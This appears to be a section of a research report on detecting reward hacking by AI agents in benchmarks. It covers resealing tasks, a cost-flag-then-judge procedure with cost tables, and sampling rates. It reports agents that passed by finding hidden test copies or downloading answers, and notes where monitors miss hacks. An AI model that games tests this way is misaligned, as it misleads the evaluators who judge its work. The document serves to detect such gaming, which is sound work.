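Luo and colleagues show why an evaluator has to test the seal. They first replay the commands from the original hack to confirm that these no longer work, then let agents try the task again and audit any new passes. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, the replay failed as intended, but an agent found another copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers deleted that copy, two models made four more attempts each. One attempt passed honestly, and none accessed the test.

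Sealing can also leave a task that few agents can solve. In one task, which asked for a description of a robot's joints and parts, three models had downloaded the answer from different websites, so the researchers blocked all network access. Each model then got three new attempts, and only Fable 5 passed, once. That pass was honest, so the task was still possible, but an agent's failure on such a difficult task is weak evidence of whether it cheated earlier.

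### A two-stage procedure

The simplest way to combine these methods is to flag runs with unusually low time or resource use, then give the flagged runs a more expensive check. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a first filter could be valuable in large studies because it reduces calls to a judge. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the second check costs.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 passing runs, 50 of them hacks, and a strict cost flag with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 5%. With the same data, a looser threshold gives a TPR of about 61% and an FPR of 20%. The judge catches 71% of the hacks it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs, and its errors are independent of the cost flag's. The last two columns compare a judge that costs one cent per run with a check that costs $7.50, the middle of *BenchShield*'s range:

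| Procedure | Runs checked | Hacks found | Honest runs flagged | At $0.01 per run | At $7.50 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every run | 1,000 | 36 | 48 | $10 | $7,500 |
| Strict cost flag, then judge | 62 | 11 | 2 | $0.62 | $465 |
| Loose cost flag, then judge | 220 | 22 | 10 | $2.20 | $1,650 |

With the one-cent judge, the strict cost flag saves about $9 but misses 25 hacks that the judge would have found. Finding those hacks costs about 38 cents each, so the evaluator should judge every run. If each run costs over a dollar, as in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, judging them all adds less than 1% to the cost of the evaluation. With the $7.50 check, finding each extra hack costs about $280, and filtering first makes much more sense.

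The one-cent estimate assumes a log of about 10,000 tokens. At the same price per token, having a judge read a million-token log would cost about $1, or about $38 for each extra hack. A cost flag is therefore more useful for long runs, human review and sealed re-runs than for short logs that a language model can read cheaply. A trained encoder may be a better first filter if it works on the agent in question, but it needs thousands of labelled runs.

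In practice, an evaluator could combine the checks as follows:

1. Calculate the residual of every passing run, using honest runs or secure tasks as the baseline.
2. Have a judge read all passing runs if this is affordable. Otherwise, have it read the flagged runs and a random sample of the others.
3. Compare the judge's evidence with file-access, network and grading records.
4. If the case is still unclear, remove the suspected shortcut, test the seal and repeat the task several times.
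5. Change the score only if the evidence identifies how the run passed without doing the intended work.

Where the judge reads every transcript, the resource flag can still help decide which disputed cases to re-run first. It can also pick out runs that the judge cleared but that used surprisingly few resources. This matters most when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the hacks in *Terminal Wrench* when given only the agent's actions.

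The random sample in step 2 shows how much the cost flag misses. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a judge that catches half of all violations has to read about 120 logs without finding one before an evaluator can rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. Human reviewers who catch 80% need to read about 75. In the example with the strict cost flag, 3.7% of the unflagged runs are hacks, so a sample of 120 would contain four or five hacks on average, and the judge would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one.
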